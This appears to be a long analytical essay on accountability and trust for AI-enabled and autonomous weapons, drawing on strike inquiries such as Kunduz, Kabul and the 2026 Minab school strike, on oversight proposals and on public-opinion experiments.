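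| Test results | Manufacturer and ministry | The buyer, if the contract says so | Trade secrets, or tests that left out the real conditions |
| Authorisation | Headquarters and the launching unit | Superiors and military investigators | Secrecy, or orders that nobody wrote down |
| System logs | The weapon and its ground station | Technical staff | Jamming, the explosion, or data that nobody can interpret |
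| Strike assessment | Intelligence staff | Commanders | Nobody orders one, or nobody can reach the site |
| Inquiry | The command that ordered it | Senior officers and ministers | Delay, or witnesses who protect themselves |
| Published report | The minister or commander who decides on release | Everyone, apart from redacted passages | Political timing |

### Reviews and tests before fielding

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon, but not to disclose their findings. Malik and colleagues write that no state has publicly disclosed such a review of an AI-driven cyber tool. Reviews of weapons that use software also go out of date quickly, because an update can change what a weapon attacks.

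Test results tend to reach the public through journalists. Bloomberg published Pentagon figures on the Maven targeting system in 2024, and Air Force Times cites them. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In conditions such as bad weather, Maven was correct less than 30% of the time. These figures are too old to describe Maven now.

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Under the 2023 version, most autonomous weapons must pass a senior review before formal development and another before fielding. The Pentagon's heads of policy and of research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon at the first review. The head of acquisition replaces the research chief at the second. The reviewers check, among other things,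 that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate human judgment and that the weapon has been tested in realistic conditions. Some weapons that defend bases or ships under an operator's supervision are exempt. In cases of urgent military need, which are common in war, the deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review, but not the legal review.

Winter's commentary in JURIST, written after July 2026, still quotes the directive's definition as Pentagon doctrine. But a directive is an internal order that the Pentagon can rewrite without a vote in Congress. Legislation from 2023 requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees within 30 days if it does so, and a 2024 law added annual reports on which lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. Some legislators therefore receive part of the record, but the public and the victims receive none of it under these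 laws.

Britain's rules are in Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. *What does “trust” mean in relation to AI systems?*, a training card made with the ministry's research laboratory, summarises three of the requirements in JSP 936. Staff must be qualified to understand a system's behaviour and limits, designers must make its workings understandable, and the ministry must keep assessing it while it is in service. The last requirement is the most useful to a later inquiry because it produces records of how the system behaved in use as well as in trials.

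JSP 936 covers military AI in general, but the American senior review covers only autonomous weapons. Software that helps people choose targets can therefore fall outside the American review, even if it influences thousands of strikes.

### What survives the explosion

An attack drone usually destroys its own computer when it strikes. Some drones have no radio link to send data back, and the enemy may jam the link on those that do. In Zaporizhzhia, investigators learned what the drone would attack because a computer happened to survive with unencrypted data on it, but an accountability system should not depend on such luck.

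Some of the most important records of a strike can be kept at headquarters, where jamming cannot erase them. Before launch, a unit can store the software version, the permitted types of target, the search area, the time limit and the name of the officer who approved the mission.

The drone's images are harder to preserve. Suppose it evaluates 20 possible targets and keeps a 50-kilobyte picture of each. Sending that one megabyte over a weak link of 100 kilobits per second would take 80 seconds. The amount of data is manageable, but transmitting for that long may reveal the drone's position, so commanders will often prefer that it not transmit. When they do, they should have to accept tighter limits on where they use it.

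Even a complete log might not explain the choice of target. Responsible Statecraft's *Who is responsible when an AI weapon pulls the trigger?* argues that officers who approve AI-generated targets are ratifying recommendations "whose premises they cannot inspect", and it calls for mandatory disclosure of algorithms after strikes. Disclosure alone would be of limited help, because a neural network's behaviour depends on millions of learned numbers that nobody can interpret just by reading them. Investigators could learn more by running the same version of the software on the saved pictures and changing one detail at a time to see when it stops mistaking, say, a bus for an army truck. A manufacturer worried about trade secrets could let them do this at its own facilities. They could not do it at all if the army had overwritten that version of the software.

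An account of a strike also requires someone to examine what the weapon hit. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, considers this more important than whether a human or a machine makes the decision. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Lewis says that armies cannot tell whether their AI tools make things better or worse unless they assess the tools' effects. Lewis adds that armies rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so they do not get them.

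### Kunduz and Kabul

Two American strikes in Afghanistan show how much information an inquiry can obtain when people made every decision. On 3 October 2015, an AC-130 gunship attacked a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) in Kunduz. The attack killed at least 42 people, according to Crootof (2026) in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*.

The military released a redacted report of about 3,000 pages the following April. The crew had taken off early, without a full briefing or loading the list of protected sites, and a data link failed in flight. The crew was looking for a building that Taliban fighters had seized, but matched its description to the hospital. MSF staff telephoned the military during the attack, but the firing continued. The military disciplined 16 people and charged nobody with a crime, saying they had not meant to hit a hospital. MSF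 asked for an independent international inquiry, but neither the United States nor Afghanistan agreed.

On 29 August 2021 a US drone crew killed Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker, and nine members of his family in Kabul. Seven of the dead were children. The crew had followed his car for hours, believing that he was preparing a bombing. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs called the strike "righteous". The New York Times then used security camera footage to show that the suspicious containers in the car probably held water, and a week later the Pentagon admitted its mistake. Drone video showed a child at the site two minutes before the launch. An air force general who reviewed the case blamed poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read ambiguous evidence as support for existing beliefs. He found no violation of the law, and nobody lost their job. The newspaper had to sue for part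 of the original investigation, which it received in 2023.

The New York Times obtained a hidden Pentagon archive on civilian deaths in the air war in the Middle East. In one case from Ramadi, Iraq, American forces bombed a building after watching a man drag inside an "unknown heavy object" that was actually a child. None of the failures the newspaper describes from the archive led to a finding of wrongdoing.

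So keeping humans in charge of every decision does not guarantee accountability. In Bovens's terms, the Kunduz inquiry produced a good explanation but mild consequences, and the army was both the actor and the forum. Still, investigators in both cases could ask the crews what they had seen and why they fired.

### The school in Minab

Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during school hours on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. Airwars (2026), a group that identifies victims by name, counts at least 157 dead. Iranian officials put the toll at more than 175 (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

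American forces planned their strikes with the Maven Smart System, which helped them hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes a program in which staff plan strikes by clicking, dragging and dropping, which can cut days of work to minutes. Maven is not an autonomous weapon, since people approve the targets and a Tomahawk then flies to the location they have chosen. The Minab strike shows how hard it is to get an account even when there are people to ask.

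The physical facts are fairly clear. Weapons specialists identified the missile as a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that an internal military investigation pointed to American responsibility. *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), an article in the partisan outlet Crust News that relays larger outlets' reporting, attributes the coordinates to an intelligence database that still listed the school as part of a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard compound. A wall had separated the two for about a decade. The mistake was easy to discover. Reuters found the school online (*Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*), and satellite pictures showed the wall and a separate entrance.

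The role of AI in the strike is disputed. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. The newspaper also reported that Claude, Anthropic's language model, worked with Palantir's Maven software to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. In an interview cited by Amnesty International USA, Anthropic's chief executive said he did not know whether or how the military had used Claude to select targets in Iran. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir said there was no evidence its software was at fault. That month, IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) reported that an unreleased Pentagon review blamed old intelligence, cuts to the staff who work on civilian harm, and reliance on Maven. According to Crust News, Bloomberg's October account of the review also included "overreliance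 on AI".

These versions may be compatible. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) recounts that three sources told CNN in July that the military's target-development platform had repeatedly displayed warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". If so, the software worked as intended and people overrode it. They may have done so because they had to approve targets at a pace only software made possible. "Overreliance" could also mean that they assumed the system had already checked the data. These explanations call for different remedies, and outsiders cannot choose between them without the report.

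The Pentagon had not published its report by 26 November, when O'Connor's article appeared. In March investigators began interviewing the service members involved, and in April they delivered their findings to Central Command, which runs the war, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. By June the Pentagon had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the Revolutionary Guard base, according to Airwars. An official told AP (2026), however, that the military had evidence almost immediately that something had hit the school's site. President Trump said in June, "I don't think it was us." In July more than two dozen Democratic senators demanded an unclassified account within a week, and the Pentagon replied that the investigation was continuing. In October Bloomberg reported that advisers to the defence secretary, Pete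 Hegseth, would hold the nearly finished report until after the midterm elections on 3 November.

The military also skipped its usual third-phase assessment of the strike, a detailed intelligence review. One official complained that Central Command had "locked down the investigation". Another told CNN that a broader inquiry from outside the command had replaced the assessment because the two could not run at the same time. An outside inquiry was the better choice, since Central Command should not judge its own strike. But the inquiry's independence matters little if the command receives the findings and does not release them.

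A UN fact-finding mission published first. It interviewed 73 people for a wider report on Iran and studied satellite images, videos and munitions, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026). AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact and found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The State Department said it gave the findings no credibility.

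The mission has strong evidence of where the missiles were aimed but weaker evidence of what the planners believed, because that evidence is in American databases and the memories of American officers. The missiles could have been aimed at the building without the planners knowing it was a school. The missing report could show whether they knew, or at least who dismissed the warnings.

### Oversight in three layers

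Ilse Verdiesen, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Virginia Dignum proposed a way to find such breaks in *Accountability and Control Over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2021). They adopt Bovens's idea of explaining oneself to a forum and argue that a forum needs some control over what it judges. Their framework divides control into three layers:

- **Technical.** Engineers build in ways to steer the weapon, monitor it and correct it.
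- **Socio-technical.** Operators and commanders work with the weapon under procedures and training that let them understand and direct it.
- **Governance.** Parliaments, courts and other institutions set limits and demand explanations.

Each of the three layers needs controls before, during and after deployment, which makes nine sets of controls. The paper compares these with the controls the Dutch armed forces already use and finds that some would be missing for autonomous weapons.

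The grid also describes Minab well. If CNN's sources are right, a technical control worked, because the system displayed its warnings. The socio-technical layer failed when officials ignored them, and the governance layer failed when the Pentagon did not answer the senators. Better warnings would not have fixed either failure.

However, including parliamentary oversight in a grid does not give a parliament the power to carry it out. That oversight is weakest during deployment, since legislators usually debate a war before it starts and investigate it afterwards.

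### Notice within 72 hours

In October 2026 Malik and colleagues proposed a legal duty to report certain cyber weapons to a legislative committee. It covers only those that can start an offensive operation without a person approving the individual attack, and that might affect civilian infrastructure. Within 72 hours of authorising one, the government would have to tell the committee what the weapon may target and what side effects it foresees. The government would also have to confirm that it had established who was deploying and commanding the weapon, and that somebody had weighed the civilian harm against the military advantage. The committee would later publish a redacted summary.

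A ministry could easily write an empty notice, so the committee could hold a closed session to question the technical staff who did the internal review. The theory is that keeping false testimony consistent is harder than writing a false document. Malik and colleagues concede that nobody has directly tested this theory in secret oversight.

They then compared six existing bodies and found that most of them could not lawfully receive the notice.

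| Body | Legal access to secret material in general | Could it receive the notice? |
|---|---|---|
| UK Intelligence and Security Committee | Yes | No: it may examine an operation only once it and the prime minister agree that the operation is not ongoing |
| US congressional intelligence committees | Yes | Yes for covert action by intelligence agencies, but not for operations under military authority |
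| Australian Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security | Yes | No: the law excludes particular operations, whether past, current or proposed |
| French parliamentary delegation on intelligence | Yes | No: the law excludes current operations and the government's instructions about them |
| German Parliamentary Oversight Panel | Partly: the government must inform it but can refuse | No for military operations: it oversees the intelligence services, not the army's cyber forces |
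| Indian Standing Committee on Defence | No | No |

At most one of the six qualifies, and only for some operations. Malik and colleagues attribute this to a bargain in which governments let legislators see secrets and legislators promised not to interfere in ongoing operations. As a check, they had a language model classify the same laws three times. Each time, it classified only the American committees as clearly able to receive a notice, with Germany a partial case. This is weak confirmation because runs of one model can share a mistake, but anyone can look up the legal provisions.

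The proposed remedy builds on a Canadian rule that lets a minister stop a committee from reviewing an ongoing operation only by giving reasons, and only until the operation ends. Malik and colleagues would add a duty to hand over the authorisation record at the start. The committee would have no veto, but someone outside the government would hold a dated document that officials could not quietly rewrite after a disaster.

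If the duty to give notice were extended to armed drones, it would have to apply when a commander approves a type of weapon for a particular area and purpose, because a brigade that launches 200 drones a month cannot send 200 useful notices. American law already requires written notice to Congress within 48 hours of certain sensitive military operations. Malik and colleagues describe this category as built around killing or capturing specific people. A weapon that searches for a class of target might fall outside it because nobody has named the person it will kill.

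### Investigators who do not work for the army

Legislators can demand documents, but few can examine a neural network. Responsible Statecraft therefore calls for independent investigations modelled on the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), with binding access to evidence.

Under those rules, the country where an airliner crashes leads the investigation. The countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft can each send a representative. Investigators should issue a preliminary report within 30 days and aim to finish within a year. Their only purpose is to prevent further accidents, while police and courts look for culprits separately. The rules restrict the use of cockpit recordings and witness statements for anything other than prevention, which encourages people to talk, much as blame-free reporting does.

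The system for investigating air crashes can work even when a weapon causes the crash. In July 2014 a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine, killing 298 people. Ukraine handed the investigation to the Dutch Safety Board, which identified the weapon as a Russian-made Buk missile in October 2015. A separate criminal inquiry led a Dutch court to convict three men in their absence in 2022, but Russia has not handed them over.

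An investigation works much less well when the country conducting it fired the missile. In January 2020 Iranian air defences shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran, killing 176 people. Iran led the inquiry because the aircraft had crashed on its territory, and its final report blamed an operator's mistake. Canada, which had lost many citizens and residents, objected that the report did not explain how the mistake could happen.

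After a drone strike, two countries at war would each hold part of the evidence. If the attacked country led the inquiry, as ICAO's rules would suggest, the attacker would have to hand its military secrets to an enemy. A neutral team could examine both sets of evidence, but only if states had agreed before the war to admit it, and few armies would accept such an agreement.

A more modest step, which needs no agreement with the enemy, would be for an army to deposit a cryptographic fingerprint with an outside body whenever it approves a new software version or mission file. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the file. It reveals nothing about the contents, but it no longer matches if anyone alters them. The army could still withhold its files, but if it handed them over, investigators could check that nobody had changed them since the strike.

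## How accountability could support trust

Investigators who can check that nobody has altered a drone's files can give a more credible account of a strike, but people may still not trust the army that launched it. In her lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the British philosopher Onora O'Neill describes two ways accountability can support trust. It gives people a reason to behave well, because they may be caught and penalised if they don't. It also produces evidence that non-experts can use to decide whom to trust, as parents do with school inspections. After a wrongful killing, accountability can also bring the family compensation and show that the army thinks the death matters.

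Which of these helps most depends on who has to trust whom. Soldiers rely on the weapon, commanders on the people who made and tested it, citizens on their armed forces, and governments on what other governments tell them.

### Soldiers and the weapon

Roff and Danks (2018) argue in *Trust but Verify* that soldiers will find it hard to trust autonomous weapons because such weapons are neither ordinary equipment nor comrades. In slides from a talk, *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, they set out the argument by distinguishing "thin" from "thick" trust.

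Thin trust means knowing what something will do. *A Value-based Trust Assessment Model for Multi-agent Systems* (2019) repeats Roff and Danks's example of a driver who trusts a car to start without knowing how the engine works. This trust comes from past behaviour, so it applies only in familiar situations.

Thick trust means knowing why someone acts, including what they value and believe. Suppose two soldiers are searching a building and find an injured child on the stairs. They never trained for this, but each can predict that the other will stop because they know what the other cares about. Roff and Danks think soldiers need only thin trust in their equipment but must have thick trust in one another, since training cannot cover everything that happens in battle.

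Both kinds of trust are harder to have in an autonomous weapon. If it adapts its plans, it may do something new even in a familiar place, so its past behaviour is a poor guide. It also has no human beliefs or desires, so soldiers can't predict its actions by imagining themselves in its position. Roff and Danks conclude that, paradoxically, more autonomy leads to less trust, at least in the near future.

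They mean machines that plan beyond their immediate goal, which they thought were probably still to come. A drone that flies to a fixed point and looks for a propane tank is much closer to ordinary equipment. Thin trust may be enough for it, as long as soldiers use it only in the conditions where testers tried it.

In Increment's interview *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, Danks suggests how soldiers could understand the values of a machine even though it has no human reasons. People who order a robot to clear a room of hostile forces may not know whom it will treat as hostile. To trust it in a new situation, they need to know what it prioritises. A machine can have priorities without having feelings, and its designers can tell soldiers, for example, whether it will give up a target to avoid harming a bystander.

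Roff and Danks propose three remedies and suggest that armies may need all of them:

- **A handler.** One soldier specialises in the weapon, much as a dog handler specialises in a dog, and learns when it is likely to misbehave.
- **Training with the whole unit.** The weapon joins the soldiers at boot camp or on low-stakes missions, so they see how it behaves before their lives depend on it.
- **A new way of developing and buying weapons.** The process has to leave everyone involved with an understanding of the weapon and its uses.

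Wood (2026) develops the comparison with dogs in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*. A Labrador trained to hunt and one trained to guide a blind person will both fetch an object, but the hunting dog will bolt after it while the guide dog first keeps its owner safe. Handlers learn such differences through familiarity. Wood notes that pet owners often trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, although the psychologist knows more about why animals behave as they do. But Wood concedes in a footnote that owners are not always better at predicting what their pets will do. This is a serious problem for the analogy, because handlers could grow more confident in a weapon without getting better at predicting what it will do.

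A dog handler can also get to know one dog by working with it day after day. An attack drone usually destroys itself on its first mission, so its handler can get to know only the model, and an update can change how every drone of that model behaves. Armies would therefore have to repeat part of the training after each major update.

Accountability could make a handler more useful to the other soldiers. Danks points out in the Increment interview that, in Western militaries, whoever deploys an autonomous weapon will be responsible if it goes wrong, so armies have a strong reason not to use weapons they do not trust. If a handler must answer for launching a drone near their own platoon and launches it anyway, the platoon learns that someone who knows the drone considers it safe. But the platoon learns nothing from the launch if the handler had no right to refuse. The handler is then another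 operator in a moral crumple zone, who takes the blame for other people's decisions.

### Commanders, manufacturers and testers

Commanders cannot get to know every weapon in this way, but they need to know how each one will behave. Liivoja, Massingham and colleagues, who study the law of war, write that the lawful use of an autonomous weapon depends heavily on the user's confidence that it will work as expected.

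That confidence takes a lot of testing. A drone that attacks the wrong target once in 100 missions would still have about a 5% chance of passing 300 independent tests without a mistake. To rule out an error rate of one in 1,000 with the same confidence, testers would need about 3,000 flawless tests. A brigade can't run that many, so its commander has to trust that someone else ran them under realistic conditions and reported any failures.

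*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a way to give commanders better evidence. Companies would have to show that their AI systems meet standards for robustness, oversight and explainability before they could win a contract. A standard document would list the tests, representative training data, suitable uses and known ways the system can fail. *AI-Enabled Weapons and Just Preparation for War* (Davidovic and Regan, 2023) argues that testing should continue from "cradle to grave", which would also catch faults that appear only after an update or a change in the enemy's tactics.

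These documents would deserve more trust if a named engineer signed them and faced a penalty for hiding a fault. Krause (2021), in *Trusted autonomous systems in defence*, notes that trust in a system depends partly on trust in its inventor, its owner and the organisation that issues it. But commanders should not prefer a manufacturer only because it has reported the fewest faults, since a company that reports more may be looking harder for them.

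### Citizens and the armed forces

Most citizens will never see a test report and could not judge one if they did. In her 2002 Reith Lectures, excerpted in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, O'Neill recommends "intelligent accountability", in which people explain their work to independent judges who have the time and experience to assess it. For most voters, a short judgment by people who know how drones fail would be more useful than thousands of redacted pages. Voters would still have to trust the judges, and O'Neill accepts that no system of checks can eliminate the need for trust.

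An article in War on the Rocks, an American defence magazine, argues that armies need a transparent procedure for correcting failures and holding the right people accountable if they want to keep the public's trust. It compares AI weapons with American landmines in South Korea, which lie in marked and monitored minefields, so it is clear who is in charge if one hurts the wrong person. A known location and a known commander can help establish responsibility, but a drone that searches a district moves around, so it needs a record of who sent it there.

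Compensation and an apology matter most to the victims, who are often foreigners, but they may also affect trust at home. If an army pays a family promptly and admits what it did, its citizens learn something about its values, which is close to what Roff and Danks mean by thick trust. Citizens would also learn about those values if they found out that the army had paid a family in exchange for silence.

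### States and one another's assurances

Until the UN talks produce binding rules, governments will have to rely on one another's assurances. The phrase "trust but verify", which Roff and Danks took for their title, comes from Cold War arms control. Ronald Reagan used it about agreements with the Soviet Union and said he would rather bet on American technology than on Soviet promises.

Verification is much weaker for autonomous weapons than it was for nuclear missiles. The United States could count Soviet missile silos by satellite, but satellite images cannot show whether a drone's software waits for a human to approve each attack. A government could also show inspectors one version of the software and install another after they left.

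Accountability can help allies trust each other. They can share test records, let each other's officers attend inquiries, and agree in advance who will compensate civilians if one ally's drone kills them on another's territory. Rivals will not do these things, but a record of honest admissions could still help in a crisis. If an autonomous drone strays across a border and destroys a radar station, the neighbouring government may have only hours to decide whether this was an attack. It has more reason to believe an explanation from a government that has admitted earlier malfunctions than from one that always denies them.

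### Trusting a reliable weapon when nobody answers for it

Soldiers and citizens might trust a weapon that almost never made mistakes, even if nobody had to answer for it. Most people ride in lifts without knowing who would be responsible if one fell.

Wood makes a related argument about weapons whose workings nobody can see. Psychological research by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman divides trust into "performance trust", the judgment that someone is reliable and capable, and "moral trust", the judgment that someone is sincere and ethical. Wood argues that an opaque weapon could earn all of these judgments except sincerity. People could call it capable and reliable if it succeeded in every test under many conditions, and could loosely call it ethical if it always held back when a target was unclear. Wood reasons that people trust each other without seeing into each other's minds, so they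 should not need to see inside a weapon either.

This is a good reply to those who think trust requires transparency, but accountability is still necessary. The missing quality is sincerity, which the people who report the test results need. Soldiers who rely on a spotless record trust that nobody edited it. The record may also go out of date as the enemy learns to fool the weapon, a problem that lifts do not face.

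In *No One Should Trust AI*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2018) argues that trust is a relationship between peers, so people should not trust AI at all. Instead, they should measure how likely it is to do its job and hold the humans behind it to account. This is partly a dispute about words, because Balis and O'Neill (2022), in *Trust in AI*, a study of military command for the British think tank the Royal United Services Institute, speak of trusting a machine without assuming that it has motives. But Bryson is right that a person must still answer for what a machine does, however reliable it is.

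*Reliability standards for autonomous weapons* argues that unreliability should limit when, where and how armies use an autonomous weapon, but that it does not support a blanket conclusion about all such weapons.

### Trust that an army has not earned

More worryingly, accountability could win trust for armies that don't deserve it. O'Neill observes that untrustworthy people have to hide that they are untrustworthy, because their false promises would fail if others saw through them. An army with bad weapons therefore needs to look accountable more than an honest army does. It could set up a review board, publish principles and name a general as responsible, while hiding failed tests from the board.

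Sian Troath's *Trusting technology to wage war* (2024) examines how American, British and Australian defence documents use the word "trust". The Pentagon describes trust as enabling the rapid adoption of new technology. A British policy says the armed forces must be ethical "and be seen to be ethical", and the Australian navy's strategy simply states that it will develop trusted autonomous systems. Troath argues that such language presents trustworthy weapons as inevitable and draws attention away from the political questions of whom the weapons will be used against and why. The documents also tend to contrast their own side's ethical AI with the AI of less scrupulous enemies.

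An army can legitimately want its soldiers and citizens to trust it, and the same British documents promise "justified trust" backed by evidence. Troath acknowledges that the study does not show how this language affects military decisions or whether it persuades anyone. But better testing cannot fix the problem the criticism raises. In her Tanner Lectures, the philosopher Annette Baier pointed out that members of a death squad may trust one another with good reason. An army could likewise use a perfectly reliable drone with a clear chain of command in an unjust war, and its users' trust in the drone would make the war easier to fight.

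Even sincere efforts to increase accountability can reduce trust. O'Neill complains that after Britain spent decades making its schools, hospitals and police more accountable, people reported less trust in them. One reason she gives is that targets distort the work. If a ministry had to close 90% of its strike inquiries within a month, investigators would have a reason to finish the easy ones quickly and avoid looking for more witnesses.

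The new rules may not have caused the decline in trust, since scandals can both lower trust and lead to new rules. O'Neill herself doubts that polls measure trust well, because people who say they distrust the police still call them in an emergency.

Honest disclosure can also lower trust for a while. Suppose an army's drones wrongly hit ten civilian vehicles a year and the public hears about two. The army then improves its software, cuts the number to six and reports all six. Known mistakes triple even though the drones are safer, so a minister who cares only about short-term polls would keep the old system.

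O'Neill's distinction between secrecy and deception suggests a way to limit the damage. She argues that deception is the real enemy of trust and that some secrecy is harmless. An army can keep its drones' radio frequencies secret without misleading anyone, but it deceives people if it calls a strike successful when it knows that the drone hit a bus.

### Leaving room for trust

Lawyers usually talk about controlling autonomous weapons, while engineers talk about making people trust them. McFarland notes in *Reconciling trust and control in the military use of artificial intelligence* that researchers have done very little to connect the two. Studies of management offer two models of how trust and control relate. In one, they are substitutes, so a manager who trusts an employee supervises them less. In the other, they reinforce each other, as when clear rules make it easier to rely on a colleague.

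McFarland suggests that the law should limit what a weapon may do without interfering too much in how armed forces comply. Designers should then ensure that operators never have to trust the weapon beyond those limits. For example, a rule might confine a drone to two square kilometres of open sea for 30 minutes. A separate device could enforce both limits, and the operator would trust the software only to choose among the ships inside the area.

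This division of labour is sensible, and it would spare operators from approving every movement of a machine bought for its speed. It works less well when applying the limit requires judgment. A rule that a drone may attack only where no civilians are present leaves the hardest decision to the person or system that checks for civilians. Accountability would also have to cover the choice of limits, since an operator can stay within a boundary that a commander carelessly drew around a village.

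### What should happen if accountability supports trust

If accountability supports trust, people should be more willing to accept an autonomous weapon when they know a named person must answer for its strikes. A fair test would keep the error rate and the amount of supervision the same. Otherwise, people might accept the weapon more readily because they assume the named person watches it more closely.

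Each of the four relations leads to a prediction that could turn out to be false.

| Who relies on whom | What accountability should change | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers on the weapon | They work near it more readily when its handler answers for launches and may refuse them | They care only about its error rate |
| Commanders on manufacturers and testers | They prefer suppliers that disclose faults and face penalties for hiding them | They choose suppliers with no reported faults, whatever the penalties |
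| Citizens on the armed forces | After a wrongful strike, trust recovers faster if the army explains it and compensates the family | Trust recovers just as fast when the army says nothing |
| States on one another's assurances | Allies that can see test records allow the weapon on their territory more often | Access to the records makes no difference |

People's behavior is better evidence of trust than their answers to polls, provided they have a choice. Soldiers who are required to work beside a drone reveal little about their trust in it by doing so, but a request to move to another unit reveals a lot.

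Average trust can also be misleading. Suppose one drone model hits a civilian in one attack in 1,000 and another in one attack in 50. Soldiers don't know the difference, and half are willing to work with each model. After an inspector publishes the figures, 80% are willing to work with the safer model and 20% with the other. The average is still 50%, but the soldiers' trust now matches the models' safety much more closely. Effective accountability should therefore lower trust in bad weapons as well as raise it in good ones.

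A useful experiment would compare real accountability with an imitation. Researchers could describe the same strike to two groups, telling one about an inquiry that can summon engineers and publish its findings, and the other about an inquiry that the army can close at any time. If both inquiries raised trust equally, an army that wanted only to be trusted would have no reason to choose the first kind.

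## What surveys and experiments show about blame and trust

No experiment seems to have compared how a genuine inquiry and a sham one affect trust. Researchers have mostly asked people what they think of imaginary strikes, and the exact question matters. People may support a weapon because they fear an enemy will build one, without trusting it. They may also trust a weapon to hit its target without trusting the government that chose the target.

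### Autonomy and blame for the operator

In *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) ran three survey experiments on a representative sample of the American public. They varied how much a drone system did by itself, from full human control to full machine autonomy. They measured support for using force, trust in the system, and how much participants blamed the drone's operator for a mistake that killed civilians.

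More autonomy made little difference to whether participants thought the system was reliable, but it lowered their "interpersonal trust", the kind people have in one another. Roff and Danks had expected autonomy to weaken both thin trust, which is based on past behaviour, and thick trust, which is based on values, but the American public's responses seem to match their prediction only for thick trust.

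Participants also blamed the operator less as the machine's autonomy increased. This is fair, since the operator controls less. It is also some evidence against the fear that the public will turn operators into moral crumple zones. However, the participants knew how much the machine had done. After a real accident, the public may hear about the operator's mistake long before it hears about the software, much as newspaper readers did after Three Mile Island.

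When people blame the operator less, they may blame the commander or the manufacturer instead, or they may blame nobody. Autonomy could also have lowered trust and blame separately, so having nobody to blame may not be why people trusted the system less.

### Support in nine countries

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries in January 2026: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). The uses ranged from analysing satellite images to a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

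The autonomous defence system was the least popular use in every country, but its average rating fell below the scale's midpoint of 4 only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89. The question's wording probably raised the ratings, because it described a defensive system that destroys "enemy units" and mentioned neither civilians nor mistakes. Jungherr and colleagues expect that people with moral objections to autonomous killing would have objected more strongly to an offensive weapon.

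General attitudes to AI best predicted support for its military use. Respondents rated the six military uses 0.45 points higher on average for each extra point on a scale of how much they thought AI benefits society, and 0.17 points higher for each extra point on a scale of hawkishness. The belief that machines must never decide about life and death had almost no relation to the average rating, although it was associated with lower support for the autonomous defence system. Surprisingly, people who saw more risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use. They may think their own side needs the technology because it is dangerous, but a single survey cannot show this.

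Respondents to the survey also said how far they trusted the United States, China and Russia to behave responsibly in the world. Americans who trusted their own country more were more supportive of military AI, but only by 0.06 points for each point of trust, or about a third of a point between the lowest and highest possible trust. In Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland, people who distrusted Russia were slightly more supportive. Support for a weapon is therefore a poor measure of trust, since people may want the weapon because they distrust somebody else.

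Surveys like this can show which attitudes go together but not what would change them. For *Mind over Metal*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues ran an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. They varied what participants read about the risk of hitting the wrong target, and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Participants in earlier experiments had been mostly American, and the enemy had often been a terrorist group, which might make any weapon look more acceptable. According to a February 2026 summary by Peace Research Center Prague, *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about risk had a similar effect in all four countries, and the type of enemy had no significant effect. Chinese participants were more supportive overall.

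### Accuracy against answerable officers

An earlier American experiment compared the effect of risk with the effect of accountability. For *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023) recruited 999 adults in June 2022 through Prolific, an online survey platform. The participants read about a UN-backed force fighting the armed group Boko Haram in Nigeria. The force's commander had to attack a suspected training camp in a village, and participants said whether the commander should use a remote-controlled drone or an autonomous one.

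The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions of the story. The table gives the result for each version. The 7% is the published figure, and the other percentages are approximations calculated from the published odds ratios.

| What participants read | Share who chose the autonomous drone |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the size of the risk | 7% |
| Both drones are equally likely to mistake civilians for insurgents | about 13% |
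| The risk is equal, and officers will be held accountable if the strike unlawfully kills civilians | about 15% |
| The remote-controlled drone is somewhat more likely to make this mistake | about 60% |
| The remote-controlled drone is much more likely to make this mistake | about 65% |

Making the autonomous drone somewhat safer than the other one multiplied the odds that participants would choose it by 10.24, an increase of about 47 percentage points in how often they chose it. Promising that officers would be accountable multiplied the odds by only 1.219, an increase of about two points that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.484).

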